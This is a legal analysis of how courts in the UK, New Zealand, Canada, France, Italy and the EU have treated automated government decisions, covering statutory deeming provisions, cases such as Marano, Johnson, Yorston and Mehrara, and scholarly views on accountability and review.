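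Jesse Norman, the Treasury minister responsible, told a parliamentary committee that this was "a technical measure" that would create no new charges or obligations. He said the rules would continue to work as people had understood them for years (TheyWorkForYou, *HMRC*, 2020).

### Marano and the cure after the event

Peter Marano was still in dispute with HMRC when Parliament passed section 103. HMRC had sent him a notice to file in April 2013, and he missed the January 2014 deadline. The penalties began at £100. In 2017 HMRC assessed that he owed £5,744,219 and added late-filing penalties of £574,422. Marano required HMRC to prove that an officer had given the original notice and that it had assessed the penalties properly.

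HMRC's evidence on these points consisted mostly of computer records. The First-tier Tribunal inferred that HMRC officers must have programmed the system, since there was no evidence of hacking and it was not credible that artificial intelligence had controlled the system in 2013. The Upper Tribunal regarded this inference as speculation. HMRC was known to have outsourced some of this work, and nobody had shown whose computers produced the notices. The Upper Tribunal would have allowed Marano's appeal if the older law had still applied.

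But section 103 did apply, and the Upper Tribunal held that HMRC needed to prove only that the notices were its own. The tribunal declined to depart from its 2021 decision in *Allam v HMRC*, which had also upheld HMRC's notices under the section.

The Court of Appeal unanimously agreed in *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024). Marano's lawyers argued that section 103 merely let officers use computers for administrative work once they had made the necessary decisions. Lady Justice Asplin thought this interpretation "verges on the pointless". The section distinguishes between HMRC and its officers, and the "same effect" rule would mean little if HMRC still had to prove that an officer was involved. The exception for people who had already won their cases supported her reading, because they would not have needed it if the old requirement had survived.

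The court left open whether section 103 would allow "a fully automated process in which there is no human involvement". It seems to have treated Marano's penalties as involving humans because people had designed and run the system, even if no officer looked at Marano's file before the penalties went out. Asplin wrote that HMRC can act only through individuals, whether or not they use computers, and both sides agreed that HMRC had no computers that made decisions themselves.

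She also wrote that section 103 "is not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence". *Section 103* (2020), by the law firm Travers Smith, had taken the opposite view soon after the Act passed. The section's wording does not distinguish between kinds of computer program, and the court did not need to exclude AI to decide the case. A later court might therefore treat her remark as a non-binding observation, though HMRC would be taking a risk by ignoring it.

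Ministers had some justification for calling section 103 a clarification, because HMRC had sent automated notices for years and most people had treated them as valid. But it did more than clarify the law for Marano. The Upper Tribunal considered that HMRC had failed to prove something the law required, and Parliament removed that requirement while his appeal was under way. HMRC disputed the tribunal's view of the evidence, but the Court of Appeal did not have to resolve the dispute. Taxpayers with identical notices could end up in different positions depending on whether they had obtained a ruling by March 2020.

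Section 103 also cured only one kind of defect. HMRC still has to show that a notice was its own, and a taxpayer can still argue that the amount is wrong or that there was a reasonable excuse. The section does not require HMRC to find out who programmed its computers. HMRC had less legal reason to find out after 2020, and the evidence in *Marano* suggested that it might have trouble doing so.

### Yorston and the inaccurate criminal record

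In New Zealand, Allan Yorston challenged a convictions history report, a document that few people would call a decision. The Ministry of Justice uses a computer to produce these reports from the courts' records. The report he requested in November 2023 gave the same date for each conviction and the sentence that followed, although the convictions had come earlier. The ministry traced the error to its software, which changed the conviction date to the sentencing date once a court had passed sentence. The ministry later sent him a report without conviction dates.

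Yorston, who represented himself, alleged that someone had maliciously falsified his record. He also said the police and others had relied on a record of 19 convictions, nine of which a court had quashed. He produced no copy of that record, and the courts attributed the errors they could verify to administrative mistakes.

In *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2025), Justice Radich of the High Court of New Zealand held that judicial review was not available. The ministry's software had filled in a report, which he considered "wholly administrative" and "essentially mechanical". He saw no statutory decision and no exercise of public power. The ministry had in any case corrected the report.

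The Crown (New Zealand's government) defended this reasoning on appeal. It compared the report to the files in *Jones v Accident Compensation Corporation*, which a public agency had routinely destroyed after ten years. The court in *Jones* had found no legal error for judicial review to correct. The Crown's argument is somewhat persuasive, since judges cannot usefully supervise every clerical task in government. But a program can repeat a clerical error in thousands of reports, and other people may rely on those reports for decisions with serious consequences.

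In *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026), the Court of Appeal of New Zealand rejected the argument. Justice Cull, writing for the court, noted that the ministry had adopted the system and continued to run it, and that police and judges used its data every day, including for sentencing. The ministry had also used a power in the Privacy Act 2020 to retrieve Yorston's record. In the court's view, producing such reports was an exercise of executive power and "must be amenable to review", and the ministry had "ultimate responsibility" for their accuracy.

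The court followed an earlier ruling that the question about a mechanical decision is how far review should extend, not whether review is available. It did not answer that question and dismissed the appeal because the ministry had already fixed the errors. The law firm Simpson Grierson's *Automation under review* concludes that the court did not finally settle the point. When the Supreme Court of New Zealand refused leave for a further appeal in July, in *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026), it described the Court of Appeal as "finding" that the reports were open to review. The Court of Appeal's view was clearly deliberate, but the outcome did not depend on it, so a later court would have more freedom to disagree.

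No deeming provision applied to Yorston's report. The court held the ministry responsible because the ministry ran the system, and did not ask whether any official had reached a conclusion. This is compatible with *Pintarich* because Yorston wanted to challenge what the ministry had done, so he needed to show only that it had exercised public power. Pintarich had to prove that the tax office had made a decision so that he could hold it to the result.

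Someone whose benefit a computer has stopped is usually in a position closer to Yorston's. The reasoning in *Yorston* suggests that a court could review the suspension even if New Zealand had no deeming provision for welfare decisions. The court's ability to review it would not show that the agency had the power to act by computer, and a statutory right of appeal might still depend on there being a "decision".

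### Rulings on the deeming provisions themselves

None of these cases required a court to interpret Australia's section 6A or 495A, or New Zealand's section 363A. *Marano* comes closest, because it concerns a rule that gives a computer-generated act the same effect as an officer's. An Australian court would not have to follow *Marano* but might find its reasoning persuasive, because section 6A would also achieve very little if the department had to prove that an official had made each automated decision.

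Unlike section 103, the Australian provisions apply only if an official has arranged for the program to be used and, generally, only if an official controls it. A department with records as sparse as HMRC's might struggle to prove either. A person challenging an automated decision in Australia may therefore do better to ask for evidence of the arrangement than to argue that a computer cannot make a decision.

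Perry's remarks in 2019 suggest that courts had hardly tested these provisions by then. Such disputes might seldom reach a judge for several reasons. A person whose benefit has stopped usually wants a decision to appeal against, so the deeming provision is useful to both sides. On merits review, a tribunal can replace a wrong decision without asking whether a person or a program made it. Many people also don't know that a program decided their case, and neither section 6A nor section 495A requires anyone to tell them.

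A shortage of rulings would therefore be weak evidence that the provisions are legally secure. It would also leave open whether a court would treat an official as "satisfied" of something that only a program had checked. Someone in Marano's position, who owes money only if the official's act was valid, is most likely to raise that question, but the government may change the law before a senior court can answer it.

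## Court rulings on whether automated decisions were lawful

A deeming provision gives people a decision to challenge, but they still need a reason why it was unlawful. They might argue that the rule behind the program is irrational, that the official ignored their evidence, or that nobody can explain the result. Courts in the United Kingdom, Canada and continental Europe have considered such arguments about software since 2018. None of these courts was applying a deeming provision like Australia's, but an official whom the law treats as having made a program's decision could face most of the same arguments.

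### Johnson and the salary that came early

Danielle Johnson was a school dinner lady who earned £472 a month and claimed Universal Credit, which a computer calculates for each monthly "assessment period". Because she had applied on 31 August 2017, her periods began on the last day of each month. Her employer paid her on the last working day of the month, so when the month ended on a weekend or bank holiday, her pay fell into the previous period, which might already contain a salary. The computer then counted two salaries in that period and often none in the next.

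Working parents have a work allowance, which is the amount they may earn before their benefit starts to fall. In 2018 this was £192 a month for a parent who also received help with housing costs. Each further pound of earnings reduced the benefit by 63p. The table applies the formula in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), a decision of the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, to Johnson's salary. It uses £950 as a round figure for the most she could receive.

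| | One salary | Two salaries | No salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Earnings counted** | £472 | £944 | £0 |
| **Earnings above the £192 allowance** | £280 | £752 | £0 |
| **Reduction (63%)** | £176.40 | £473.76 | £0 |
| **Universal Credit** | £773.60 | £476.24 | £950 |

Johnson would receive £1,547.20 in benefit over two ordinary months, but £1,426.24 over a month with two salaries and a month with none, although she had earned the same amount. The £120.96 difference is 63% of one work allowance, which she could not use in the month without pay or carry over. Someone with her dates had four periods without pay in 2018 and would have lost about £484 that year. Johnson put her loss at £500. The swings also made it hard to budget, and she became overdrawn in the months when she received the low payment.

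Johnson and three other working mothers with similar pay dates took the department to court. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make the Secretary of State's decisions, so they did not need to argue about who had made the decisions in their cases.

The claimants won in the lower court. The regulations required a calculation "based on the actual amounts received" in each period, and the judges read "based on" as allowing an adjustment. The Court of Appeal sided with the department on the meaning of the rule, because Parliament had meant a computer to do the calculation and the looser reading would have forced officials to consider which period every bonus, commission or advance payment belonged to.

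It did not help the Secretary of State enough on the second question, and all three judges held that she had acted irrationally by making no exception for salaries paid early.

### Why the cost of changing the software did not save the rule

The department's witnesses said that the computer system had cost £1.3 billion by September 2018 and would need about another £1 billion. One thought that a calculator able to change assessment periods would cost at least many hundreds of millions more. Another put the minimum at about £7.35 million, not counting savings lost through delay. Otherwise, staff would have to correct each case by hand, which would take about an hour and a half each time.

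Lady Justice Rose accepted that automation had advantages, including lower administrative costs, which left more money for benefits. But she did not accept that the only alternative to the existing rule was a general return to manual calculation. Anyone can work out years in advance which months will end on a weekend. A program could detect that a claimant's payday coincided with the end of an assessment period and move the second of two similar payments into the next period. This might not work in every case, but it would help most of the people affected.

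The department's records also weakened its argument. The department had amended the regulations several times "without fatally upsetting the computer". In 2012, the minister worried that claimants might manipulate their pay to get more benefit, and officials said they were working on a way to flag unusual changes in earnings. Nobody seems to have told the minister about salaries being paid early, so the department could not show that it had weighed this problem and decided to accept it.

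The cost of changing the software had to be weighed against the losses of possibly 85,000 claimants. If each lost as much as Johnson, the total would be about £41 million a year, several times the lower estimate for changing the software, although the court did not make this comparison. The department conceded that the effect was arbitrary and that no policy required it. It also worked against Universal Credit's aim of encouraging work. Claire Woods, another of the claimants, refused a promotion because receiving two of the larger salaries in one period would have cost her the whole award.

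The legal fault in Johnson's case was in the regulations, which the computer applied correctly, so a correction rule that depends on a malfunction, like section 495B of Australia's Migration Act, would not have helped her. Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, attributes the problem to the design of the computer system, which is a fair account of how it arose.

The ruling in *Johnson* is narrow. Lord Justice Underhill accepted that any workable benefit system, computerised or not, may need simple rules that produce hard results for some people. In *Pantellerisco & Ors v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2021), the same court held that the rules were not irrational when applied to a woman whose employer paid her every four weeks. Most of her assessment periods contained only four weeks' pay, which left her below a monthly earnings threshold and so subject to the benefit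 cap. *Johnson* is therefore most useful to people who can identify a common, predictable error with a fairly simple solution.

The government told Parliament in June 2020 that it would not appeal. In October it laid regulations that let it move a salary payment into a different assessment period, and a minister said in December that this would correct future cases. People who had already lost money could not simply rely on the new rule. The claimant in *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2023) had to appeal to get four benefit decisions from 2020 remade. The Upper Tribunal set all four aside as unlawful, including two that predated the Court of Appeal's ruling.

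### Canadian visa refusals and the Chinook software

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), developed a program called Chinook in 2018 to cope with growing numbers of applications for temporary visas and permits. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) describes it as a tool based on Microsoft Excel that shows an applicant's information in one view and does not use AI. Chinook also includes ready-made reasons for refusal that officers can adapt.

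Majid Haghshenas was one of the first to challenge the Canadian immigration department's use of software in its decisions. He wanted to open an elevator and escalator business in Canada, but an officer refused him a work permit, partly because his revenue forecasts were speculative. In *Haghshenas v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), he argued before Canada's Federal Court that the refusal relied on AI and could not be reasonable until the department explained how the software worked.

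Justice Brown rejected this because the evidence showed that "the Decision was made by a Visa Officer and not by software". He accepted that AI had assembled some of the material, but thought this irrelevant. Canadian courts mainly ask whether an official's reasons justify the result given the evidence and the law, and in his view that question was the same with or without AI. The case is weak authority on AI, since IRCC denies that Chinook contains any. The court also did not rely on the provision in Canada's immigration Act that allows an automated system to be used to make a decision.

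In *Raja v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), the applicant argued that Chinook let officers extract information and produce notes too quickly to be fair. He lost because he had no evidence that the program had caused the officer to miss anything important (Karas and Asadi, *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, 2026).

Applicants did better when they criticised the officer's reasons. Karas and Asadi describe two 2023 rulings by Justice Grammond. In *Safarian*, the notes consisted largely of standard phrases that seemed to come from Chinook. He set the refusal aside because the reasoning was illogical, but did not object to standard phrases as such. In *Khosravi*, the officer had not properly considered the applicant's explanation of her study plan. Grammond did not find that Chinook had caused this, but warned that a decision may be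 unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the file.

### The records that applicants could not obtain

The most thorough challenge to Chinook came in *Mehrara v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024). Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, wanted to study management in Canada so that she could run a production business. Her business had stopped operating during the pandemic. The officer saw no "logical progression" in this plan and doubted that she would return to Iran. Her lawyers filed a 1,105-page affidavit, mostly exhibits, by William Tao, an immigration lawyer who studies government automation.

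Justice Battista set the refusal aside because the officer had not explained why Mehrara's detailed reasons for needing the course were unconvincing. The affidavit had little to do with this. Mehrara's arguments about the software all failed. She claimed that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion, based partly on her estimate of how little time the officer had spent on the application, but the judge called these concerns speculative.

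She also asked the court to drop, for files processed with Chinook, the usual presumption that an officer has considered all the evidence. The judge refused, pointing out that applicants can rebut the presumption if the reasons leave out something important. That answer is reasonable when an officer at least had access to the file, but it would be much harder to presume that an official had considered the evidence if the official counted as the decision-maker only because of a deeming provision.

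Mehrara could not show what the officer had seen because IRCC deleted the material Chinook generated each day. This included the officer's working notes and a spreadsheet that could contain "risk indicators", warnings based on patterns that another tool had found in earlier applications. Her lawyers had not asked the court to order disclosure because nothing was left to disclose. Battista held that the missing material was irrelevant to her case because the working notes were temporary reminders, the other information was also in the department's main system, and that system recorded no risk indicator for her.

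He added that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", and that the record might be incomplete in another case, particularly one with risk indicators. CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools* notes that in *Ocran*, in 2022, the court had already left open a similar complaint about missing spreadsheets. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* says that *Mehrara* entitles applicants to know "not much at all" about a system.

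Later rulings have made the burden of proof more explicit. According to Torkin Manes' *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made with AI*, the court held in *Pjetracaj* (2025) that using Chinook raises no issue of fairness or reasonableness "in itself and without clear evidence". The law firm suggests that applicants may need to call technical experts and question the officer. Few visitor visa applicants could afford this, and an expert would still lack the deleted records. Karas (2026) points out in *AI and accountability* that applicants must prove how the technology affected them but often cannot get the information they need to do so.

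### France and Italy: algorithms that the administration can explain

French and Italian courts have put more of this burden on the administration. In May 2018 a group of senators referred a data protection bill to France's Constitutional Council, which can review bills before they become law. The bill allowed authorities to make some individual decisions by algorithm alone. The senators objected that officials would give up their power to self-learning programs, whose rules they could not know in advance.

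In *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), the Council conditionally upheld the provision. It reasoned that the bill only let an authority apply rules and criteria that it had defined beforehand. For that reason, and because authorities must explain each result, the Council barred them from relying solely on algorithms that revise their own rules unchecked. An authority also may not rely solely on an algorithm if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret.

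The Council's conditions do not ban machine learning. A model that an authority has trained, tested and then left unchanged does not revise its own rules, though the authority might still be unable to explain the model's results in enough detail. The conditions also apply only when an authority relies solely on an algorithm, so an official may still use a learning system for advice.

The Council returned to disclosure in 2020, when a students' union challenged a law that limited access to the algorithms universities used to sort applicants. *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) describes the dispute. The Council upheld the law, but required each university to publish its criteria after the admissions round and state how far it had used an algorithm.

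Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts. Some had to move far from home, while lower-ranked colleagues got the places they wanted. In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for a group of these teachers. The court welcomed automation for large, repetitive procedures, but it treated the algorithm as an administrative rule written by people and said judges must be able to examine it fully. Nobody could work out how the algorithm had assigned the posts, and the court held that this was enough to make the procedure unlawful.

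The Italian teachers did not have to find the error in the software. If a Canadian court had taken this approach to Mehrara's missing spreadsheet, the department would have had to explain what Chinook showed the officer. The cases differ, however, because the Italian algorithm made the assignments itself, while Chinook only assisted the officer.

In further rulings on teachers in December 2019, the Council of State required that a person be able to check the algorithm's result and confirm or reject it, and that the algorithm not discriminate. It held that a company that supplied software for use in public decisions could not keep the software's workings secret. It also saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to decisions that involve no discretion, a more permissive position than Germany's general rule or Finland's.

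### SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet

The Court of Justice of the European Union has considered what counts as an automated decision under the GDPR. Its two main rulings concern private credit agencies, but the regulation also applies to most public authorities.

*SCHUFA* (2023) concerned a German bank that refused someone a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The agency argued that it only provided information and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Under the agency's reading, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank would not know how the score worked and the agency would have no duty to explain it.

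Under *SCHUFA*, a court would have to consider how much an officer had relied on the software, whereas in *Haghshenas* it was enough that an officer had made the final decision. A benefits agency could therefore be making automated decisions if its staff nearly always accepted a program's fraud score. Those decisions could still be lawful, since the GDPR allows legislation to authorise automated decisions with suitable safeguards.

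*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) concerned a person who could not get a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that the company must explain which personal data it used and how, in terms that the person can understand. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might help to say how a change in the data would have altered the result.

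If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests and decides what the person may see. National law cannot rule out access in all such cases, though the person may still never see the protected details. UK courts need not follow either ruling, because both came after the United Kingdom left the EU.

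### Challenges that depend on the system's logic

These grounds require different amounts of knowledge about the system. People have won more often when they could see the flaw without looking inside the system, or when the law required the authority to explain how it worked.

| Ground of challenge | Result so far | What the person needed to know about the system |
|---|---|---|
| The rule has arbitrary effects | Succeeded in *Johnson*, failed in *Pantellerisco* | Only the published rule and the resulting payments |
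| The reasons do not answer the evidence | Succeeded in *Safarian*, *Khosravi* and *Mehrara* | Nothing beyond the application and the reasons |
| The software fettered the officer or hid evidence | Failed in *Raja* and *Mehrara* | What the software showed the officer and how the officer used it |
| Nobody can explain how the algorithm decided | Succeeded in the Italian teachers' cases | Nothing, because the lack of an explanation was the flaw |
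| The person did not receive a meaningful explanation | Upheld as a right in *Dun & Bradstreet* | That an automated decision had been made |

Poor reasons were still a ground for setting aside a decision in 2026. In *Farajollahi v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2026), an officer had used identical words to refuse visitor visas to a plastic surgeon from Tehran and his young daughter. The officer found that they had no significant family ties outside Canada, although the surgeon's parents lived next door to him in Tehran. The surgeon had also visited Canada three times and gone home each time. The court set both refusals aside in March without discussing software.

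An error on the face of a decision can have the same effect. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reported in November that a Federal Court judge found that a non-existent citation undermined an adjudicator's decision. Generative AI is known for inventing citations, but a person can point out that a cited case does not exist without knowing who or what invented it.

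Canadian applicants now also receive the officer's notes with a refusal letter, according to IRCC's *Explaining application refusals* (2025). Haghshenas had complained that his letter came without them, and the judge replied that he should have asked for them. Having the notes helps applicants decide whether to go to court, but they record the officer's explanation, not what the software displayed.

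In February 2026, IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026) repeated that the department's tools do not refuse applications and that officers remain accountable for every refusal. Mach reported that Tao, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed (Mehrara's lawyer) and a colleague launched an organisation that month to monitor the tools.

Those tools now do more than arrange information on a screen. In a Canadian Press story carried by CJME, the minister's press secretary listed "generating summaries for officers" among the tasks that AI assists with. Battista's conclusion in *Mehrara* depended on his finding that Chinook did not rework or characterise the evidence, whereas a summary necessarily does. If an officer relied on a summary that left out an applicant's study plan, the applicant would have a much stronger argument than Mehrara had, provided that the department had kept a copy of the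 summary.

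## What scholars and judges say deeming does to accountability

Courts have rarely ruled on how to review an automated decision that a statute treats as an official's, so most of the argument comes from legal scholars and from judges speaking outside court. Those who discuss deeming provisions mostly accept that the provisions may help people get a challenge heard in court. They are less sure how much this is worth if the official never considered the matter.

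### The case for deeming

The most practical argument for deeming is that it preserves access to review. Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era*, conclude that after *Pintarich* a fully automated decision is unlikely to count as a "decision" under Australia's main judicial review statute. They worry that departments now have a "perverse incentive" to automate to avoid review. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act largely removes that incentive by making the output the Secretary's decision even if no person considered it. The incentive may never have been very strong, because a department that has made no decision may have no legal basis for stopping a payment. But it is easier to appeal a deemed decision than to argue that point in court.

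Deeming also makes it harder for an agency to choose which of its outputs to honour. In *Pintarich*, Justice Kerr objected that the majority let the tax office disregard one part of its letter while treating the payment arrangement in the same letter as binding (Huggins, *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, 2018). Huggins argues that people will lose trust in government if officials can retract what their computers send. A deeming provision gives people some certainty about whose decision it is, but an official may still be able to replace the decision later.

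The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), a guide for departments that need legislation drafted, says that Acts must nominate a natural person, by position or title, who has "ultimate responsibility" for the decision, usually the minister or the head of the agency. A member of the public can find the holder of a position much more easily than the program's developers, and the position remains after the developers leave.

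### An author who did no reasoning

Critics reply that the named official has not done what the law expects of a decision-maker. Bateman (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, argues that public law assumes a decision-maker who can understand complicated legal texts and respond to changing circumstances. The Secretary presumably can, but did not in this case. Daly (2023), in *Accountable Automated Decision-making*, calls the usefulness of authorising provisions "somewhat questionable". He accepts that they undercut the argument that a machine makes no decision, but points out that the decision must still comply with the rest of administrative law.

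It is hard to say how some of those rules would apply, such as the rule that officials must consider what is relevant. Suppose a program suspends the benefit of someone in hospital, who complains that the Secretary ignored the hospital stay. If the fiction included the Secretary's thoughts, the department could answer that the law treats the Secretary as having considered everything relevant, and nobody could win on this ground. If the fiction covered only the act of deciding, the Secretary would have considered nothing, and every automated decision that required such consideration would be unlawful. Parliament is unlikely to have wanted either result.

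A court could instead treat the program's inputs as the matters that the Secretary considered. If the program had no way to record a hospital stay, the Secretary left it out. Sales suggests a related test for officials who rely on software. In his view, courts should examine whether the official considered:

- how the inputs relate to the purpose of the decision
- how accurately the system performs in actual use
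- how important any factors outside the system are
- how uncertain the supposed causal links are

A court reviewing a deemed decision would have to ask about the person who approved the program, and about a whole class of cases instead of one.

Officials must also use a power for the purpose for which Parliament gave it. A program has no purposes of its own, and Sales accepts that an opaque system is in tension with this rule. But the people who commissioned the program had purposes and probably left a record of them. Sales expects design documents and training manuals to become more important as evidence. If a department designed a program to suspend payments until it met a savings target, the department's planning papers might show this more clearly than the notes of a hundred officers would.

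Bias is a harder problem. Huggins (2021) explains in *Addressing Disconnection* that actual bias requires strong evidence that the decision-maker had a closed mind, while apprehended bias requires only that a fair-minded observer might think so. A program has no mind, and the Secretary can hardly have prejudged a file they never saw. A programmer's prejudice may be too remote from the decision to count. In *Hot Holdings v Creasy* (2002), the High Court held that a decision is not necessarily tainted because people who supplied information for it had an interest in the outcome.

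Huggins considers unreasonableness a more promising ground, because a court can set aside a decision that "lacks an evident and intelligible justification" without finding out what anybody was thinking. She cites *Austral Fisheries* (1993), in which the Federal Court held a decision invalid because it rested on delegated legislation containing a "statistical fallacy". A decision based on a model that relied on meaningless correlations might be invalid for the same reason. But she also describes unreasonableness as a last resort that is difficult to establish.

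Deeming cannot replace a hearing. Sales sees value in "being listened to by a fellow human being", apart from any useful information the speaker provides. The best reply is that human officials also make many routine decisions on paper, without meeting anyone, but this is less convincing for decisions about matters such as housing or someone's ability to live independently.

### Whether a program may exercise discretion

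Section 6A does not exclude discretionary decisions, and Jobberns and Guihot call the Australian provisions a "blunt legislative framework". But the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright considers, in *The use of artificial intelligence or automated processes*, that such provisions generally apply to decisions "involving non-discretionary elements". This may fairly describe how agencies use them.

Ng and colleagues report that Parliament's human rights committee raised a similar concern in 2018. The committee worried that section 495A of the Migration Act would let a program apply a "public interest" test connected with bridging visas. The minister answered that the department's programs did not exercise the minister's personal powers, but this did not rule out using programs for other discretionary powers.

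A broad authorising provision seems to let an official use a program for a discretionary decision, but it doesn't necessarily let them apply a fixed rule where the Act calls for judgement. Huggins cites Perry's view that using pre-programmed outcomes for discretionary decisions without human oversight could amount to a failure to exercise the discretion.

A court could reasonably expect clearer words than those of section 6A before it concluded that Parliament had removed the duty to consider individual circumstances. A department's best argument to the contrary is that Parliament knew in 2001 that computers apply fixed rules, so by allowing them for "any purposes" for which the Secretary may make decisions, it must have accepted that fixed rules would decide some discretionary matters. But section 6A would still be useful if the duty remained, because it would cover calculations and other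 decisions with one right answer.

The rule against fettering already permits some use of programs, because it allows policies that have exceptions. Sales notes that English law increasingly recognises the benefits of applying policies consistently. People sometimes have a right to a decision that follows the published policy. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel advises departments that they may need procedures setting out when the usual decision-maker "would always be satisfied" of something, or would always reach a particular decision. A program could handle those cases and send the rest to an official.

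This works only if the program can distinguish the two groups. If it fails to identify the hospital patient, the patient depends on someone correcting the decision afterwards. Under the same guidance, officials should be able to replace a decision that is not "the correct or preferable one". That wording, unlike section 101B's, would clearly cover a lawful but harsh suspension.

Under the current wording, an official can probably use a program to apply judgements the official has already made about a type of case, but probably not to avoid making a judgement in an unusual case. Kate Chaney's private member's bill would go further and generally prevent programs from making discretionary judgements, according to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

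### Reading "decision" more flexibly

Some scholars think courts could manage without the fiction that an official made the decision. *Deliberation and automation* (Ng and O'Sullivan 2019), an article on *Pintarich*, calls for a "flexible, modern interpretation" of existing principles, or for new ones. Huggins prefers Kerr's approach, under which a court would decide from the facts and context whether an agency had made a decision. A suspension could then count as a decision because the department adopted the process and the payment stopped. In *Yorston*, the New Zealand Court of Appeal reasoned similarly about the Ministry of Justice's responsibility for its computer.

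Galetta and Hofmann (2023) argue in *Evolving AI based automation* that principles of European Union law, such as good administration, can already be used to hold automated systems to account, through detailed rules set in advance, review of the results, or both. They add that public bodies might sometimes need automated systems to fulfil their constitutional duties.

The flexible approach would help people whose cases fall outside any deeming provision. But the majority in *Pintarich* rejected Kerr's approach, and a court that wanted to adopt it would have to depart from the majority's reasoning or distinguish it. Huggins also accepts that judges must keep the law stable and can deal only with the cases that people bring. *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State* (Ng, 2021) therefore proposes amending the judicial review statute so that "decision" expressly includes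 one made wholly or partly by an automated system. Parliament could make this one amendment instead of amending dozens of other Acts.

Ng's amendment would solve the problem of access to review more neatly than separate deeming provisions do. But an authorising provision would still be necessary, because the amendment would not give an official the power to use a program. Whether that power exists is what Sales calls the "first and fundamental question" for any public body. The amendment also would not identify whose decision the output was. Attribution would still be useful, because it might otherwise be unclear who had to give reasons.

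### What a deeming provision settles

People who complain that nobody is accountable may mean quite different things. Deeming helps with some of these much more than others.

| Part of accountability | What someone would want to know | Does deeming settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Validity** | Did the law allow this result? | No |
| **Reviewability** | Can a court or tribunal examine it? | Mostly, with some constitutional doubt |
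| **Reasons** | Why did I get this result? | Only who must explain it |
| **Many identical errors** | Will everyone affected get a correction? | No |
| **Compensation** | Who will pay for my other losses? | No |
| **Personal fault** | Did anyone behave improperly? | No |
| **Answerability to Parliament** | Who must explain this to elected members? | It can add a name, but the duty exists anyway |

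Robodebt shows that authorising automated decisions does not make every such decision valid. Huggins notes that section 6A expressly authorised automated decision-making while the scheme was running. Yet in *Amato v Commonwealth* (2019), the Federal Court declared, with both sides' consent, that a debt based on averaged income was unlawful. The fault lay in the method of calculation, which would have been just as unlawful if an official had used it by hand.

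### Review of an "officer of the Commonwealth"

The main constitutional doubt is whether section 75(v) of the Constitution allows review of a computer's decision, since a computer is not an "officer of the Commonwealth". A provision like section 6A attributes the decision to a Secretary, who is such an officer, and Ng and colleagues think this may make review available.

The fiction only determines who counts as having made a decision under an ordinary Act, which is a matter for Parliament. That is the reply to a possible objection that Parliament cannot use a fiction to change the meaning of the Constitution. The person then seeks an order against a real officer, for example to make the Secretary reconsider the case.

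Ng and colleagues offer two other arguments that do not need a deeming provision. Section 75(v) refers to an officer, not a decision, so a court might review what an officer does based on the computer's output, such as deducting money from a pension. The High Court also attaches great importance to this jurisdiction and might refuse to let an agency escape it by automating. These arguments are plausible, but in 2024 Hall & Wilcox still described the point as untested.

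Deeming may help less where an Act names an organisation, because courts have held that an "artificial person", such as a corporation, is not an officer of the Commonwealth. Under the Business Names Registration Act, for example, a program's decision counts as that of the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the companies regulator. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's guidance nevertheless allows departments to name an agency if it is a separate legal entity. The person affected might still use the main judicial review statute, which requires a decision under an enactment but does not require that an officer made it.

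### Reasons that the official does not have

In *Re Schouten* (2011), a tribunal asked how the social security department had worked out someone's youth allowance. According to Ng and colleagues, the department's representative could not explain it, because the database had become too complex for anyone to replicate the calculation. The rate turned out to be correct. Section 6A had been in force for about ten years by then, but making the Secretary legally responsible had not ensured that anyone could explain the figure. The tribunal member pointed out that people cannot challenge a decision without "a plain English explanation" of its basis.

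Huggins cites Bateman's point that reasons must come from the person who exercised the power, not from, say, a lawyer. Under a deeming provision, that person is the Secretary, who did not work out the result. This may hurt the department more than the applicant. Hall & Wilcox note that if the stated reasons do not justify the result, a court may infer that no good reasons exist.

The applicant may still struggle to bring a challenge. Courts generally presume that officials have met the legal conditions for using a power, and treating a program's decision as an official's could extend that presumption to the program. Sales suggests that where there are signs of a wider fault, courts could require the authority to explain the system, because the authority has the information. He also thinks the duty of candour, which requires public bodies to disclose the relevant facts to the court, should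 apply before proceedings begin. Applicants in England normally have at most three months to start a case, and he thinks judges should extend this limit more readily where a system is opaque.

### One error in thousands of decisions

A deeming provision turns a single programming error into thousands of separate decisions by the same official. This could help, because one person may then have the power to correct them all. But most of the Australian Acts do not require the official to use that power, and a court case usually concerns only the people who brought it.

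Huggins points out that even a successful challenge for bias would not ensure that anyone reprogrammed the system. Australian courts also cannot rule in advance on whether a program applies the law correctly, because the Constitution prevents federal courts from giving advisory opinions. An error must usually affect someone before a court can consider it. Daly adds that a court may be able to do little more than declare a faulty system unlawful, citing the algorithm used for British examination grades as an example.

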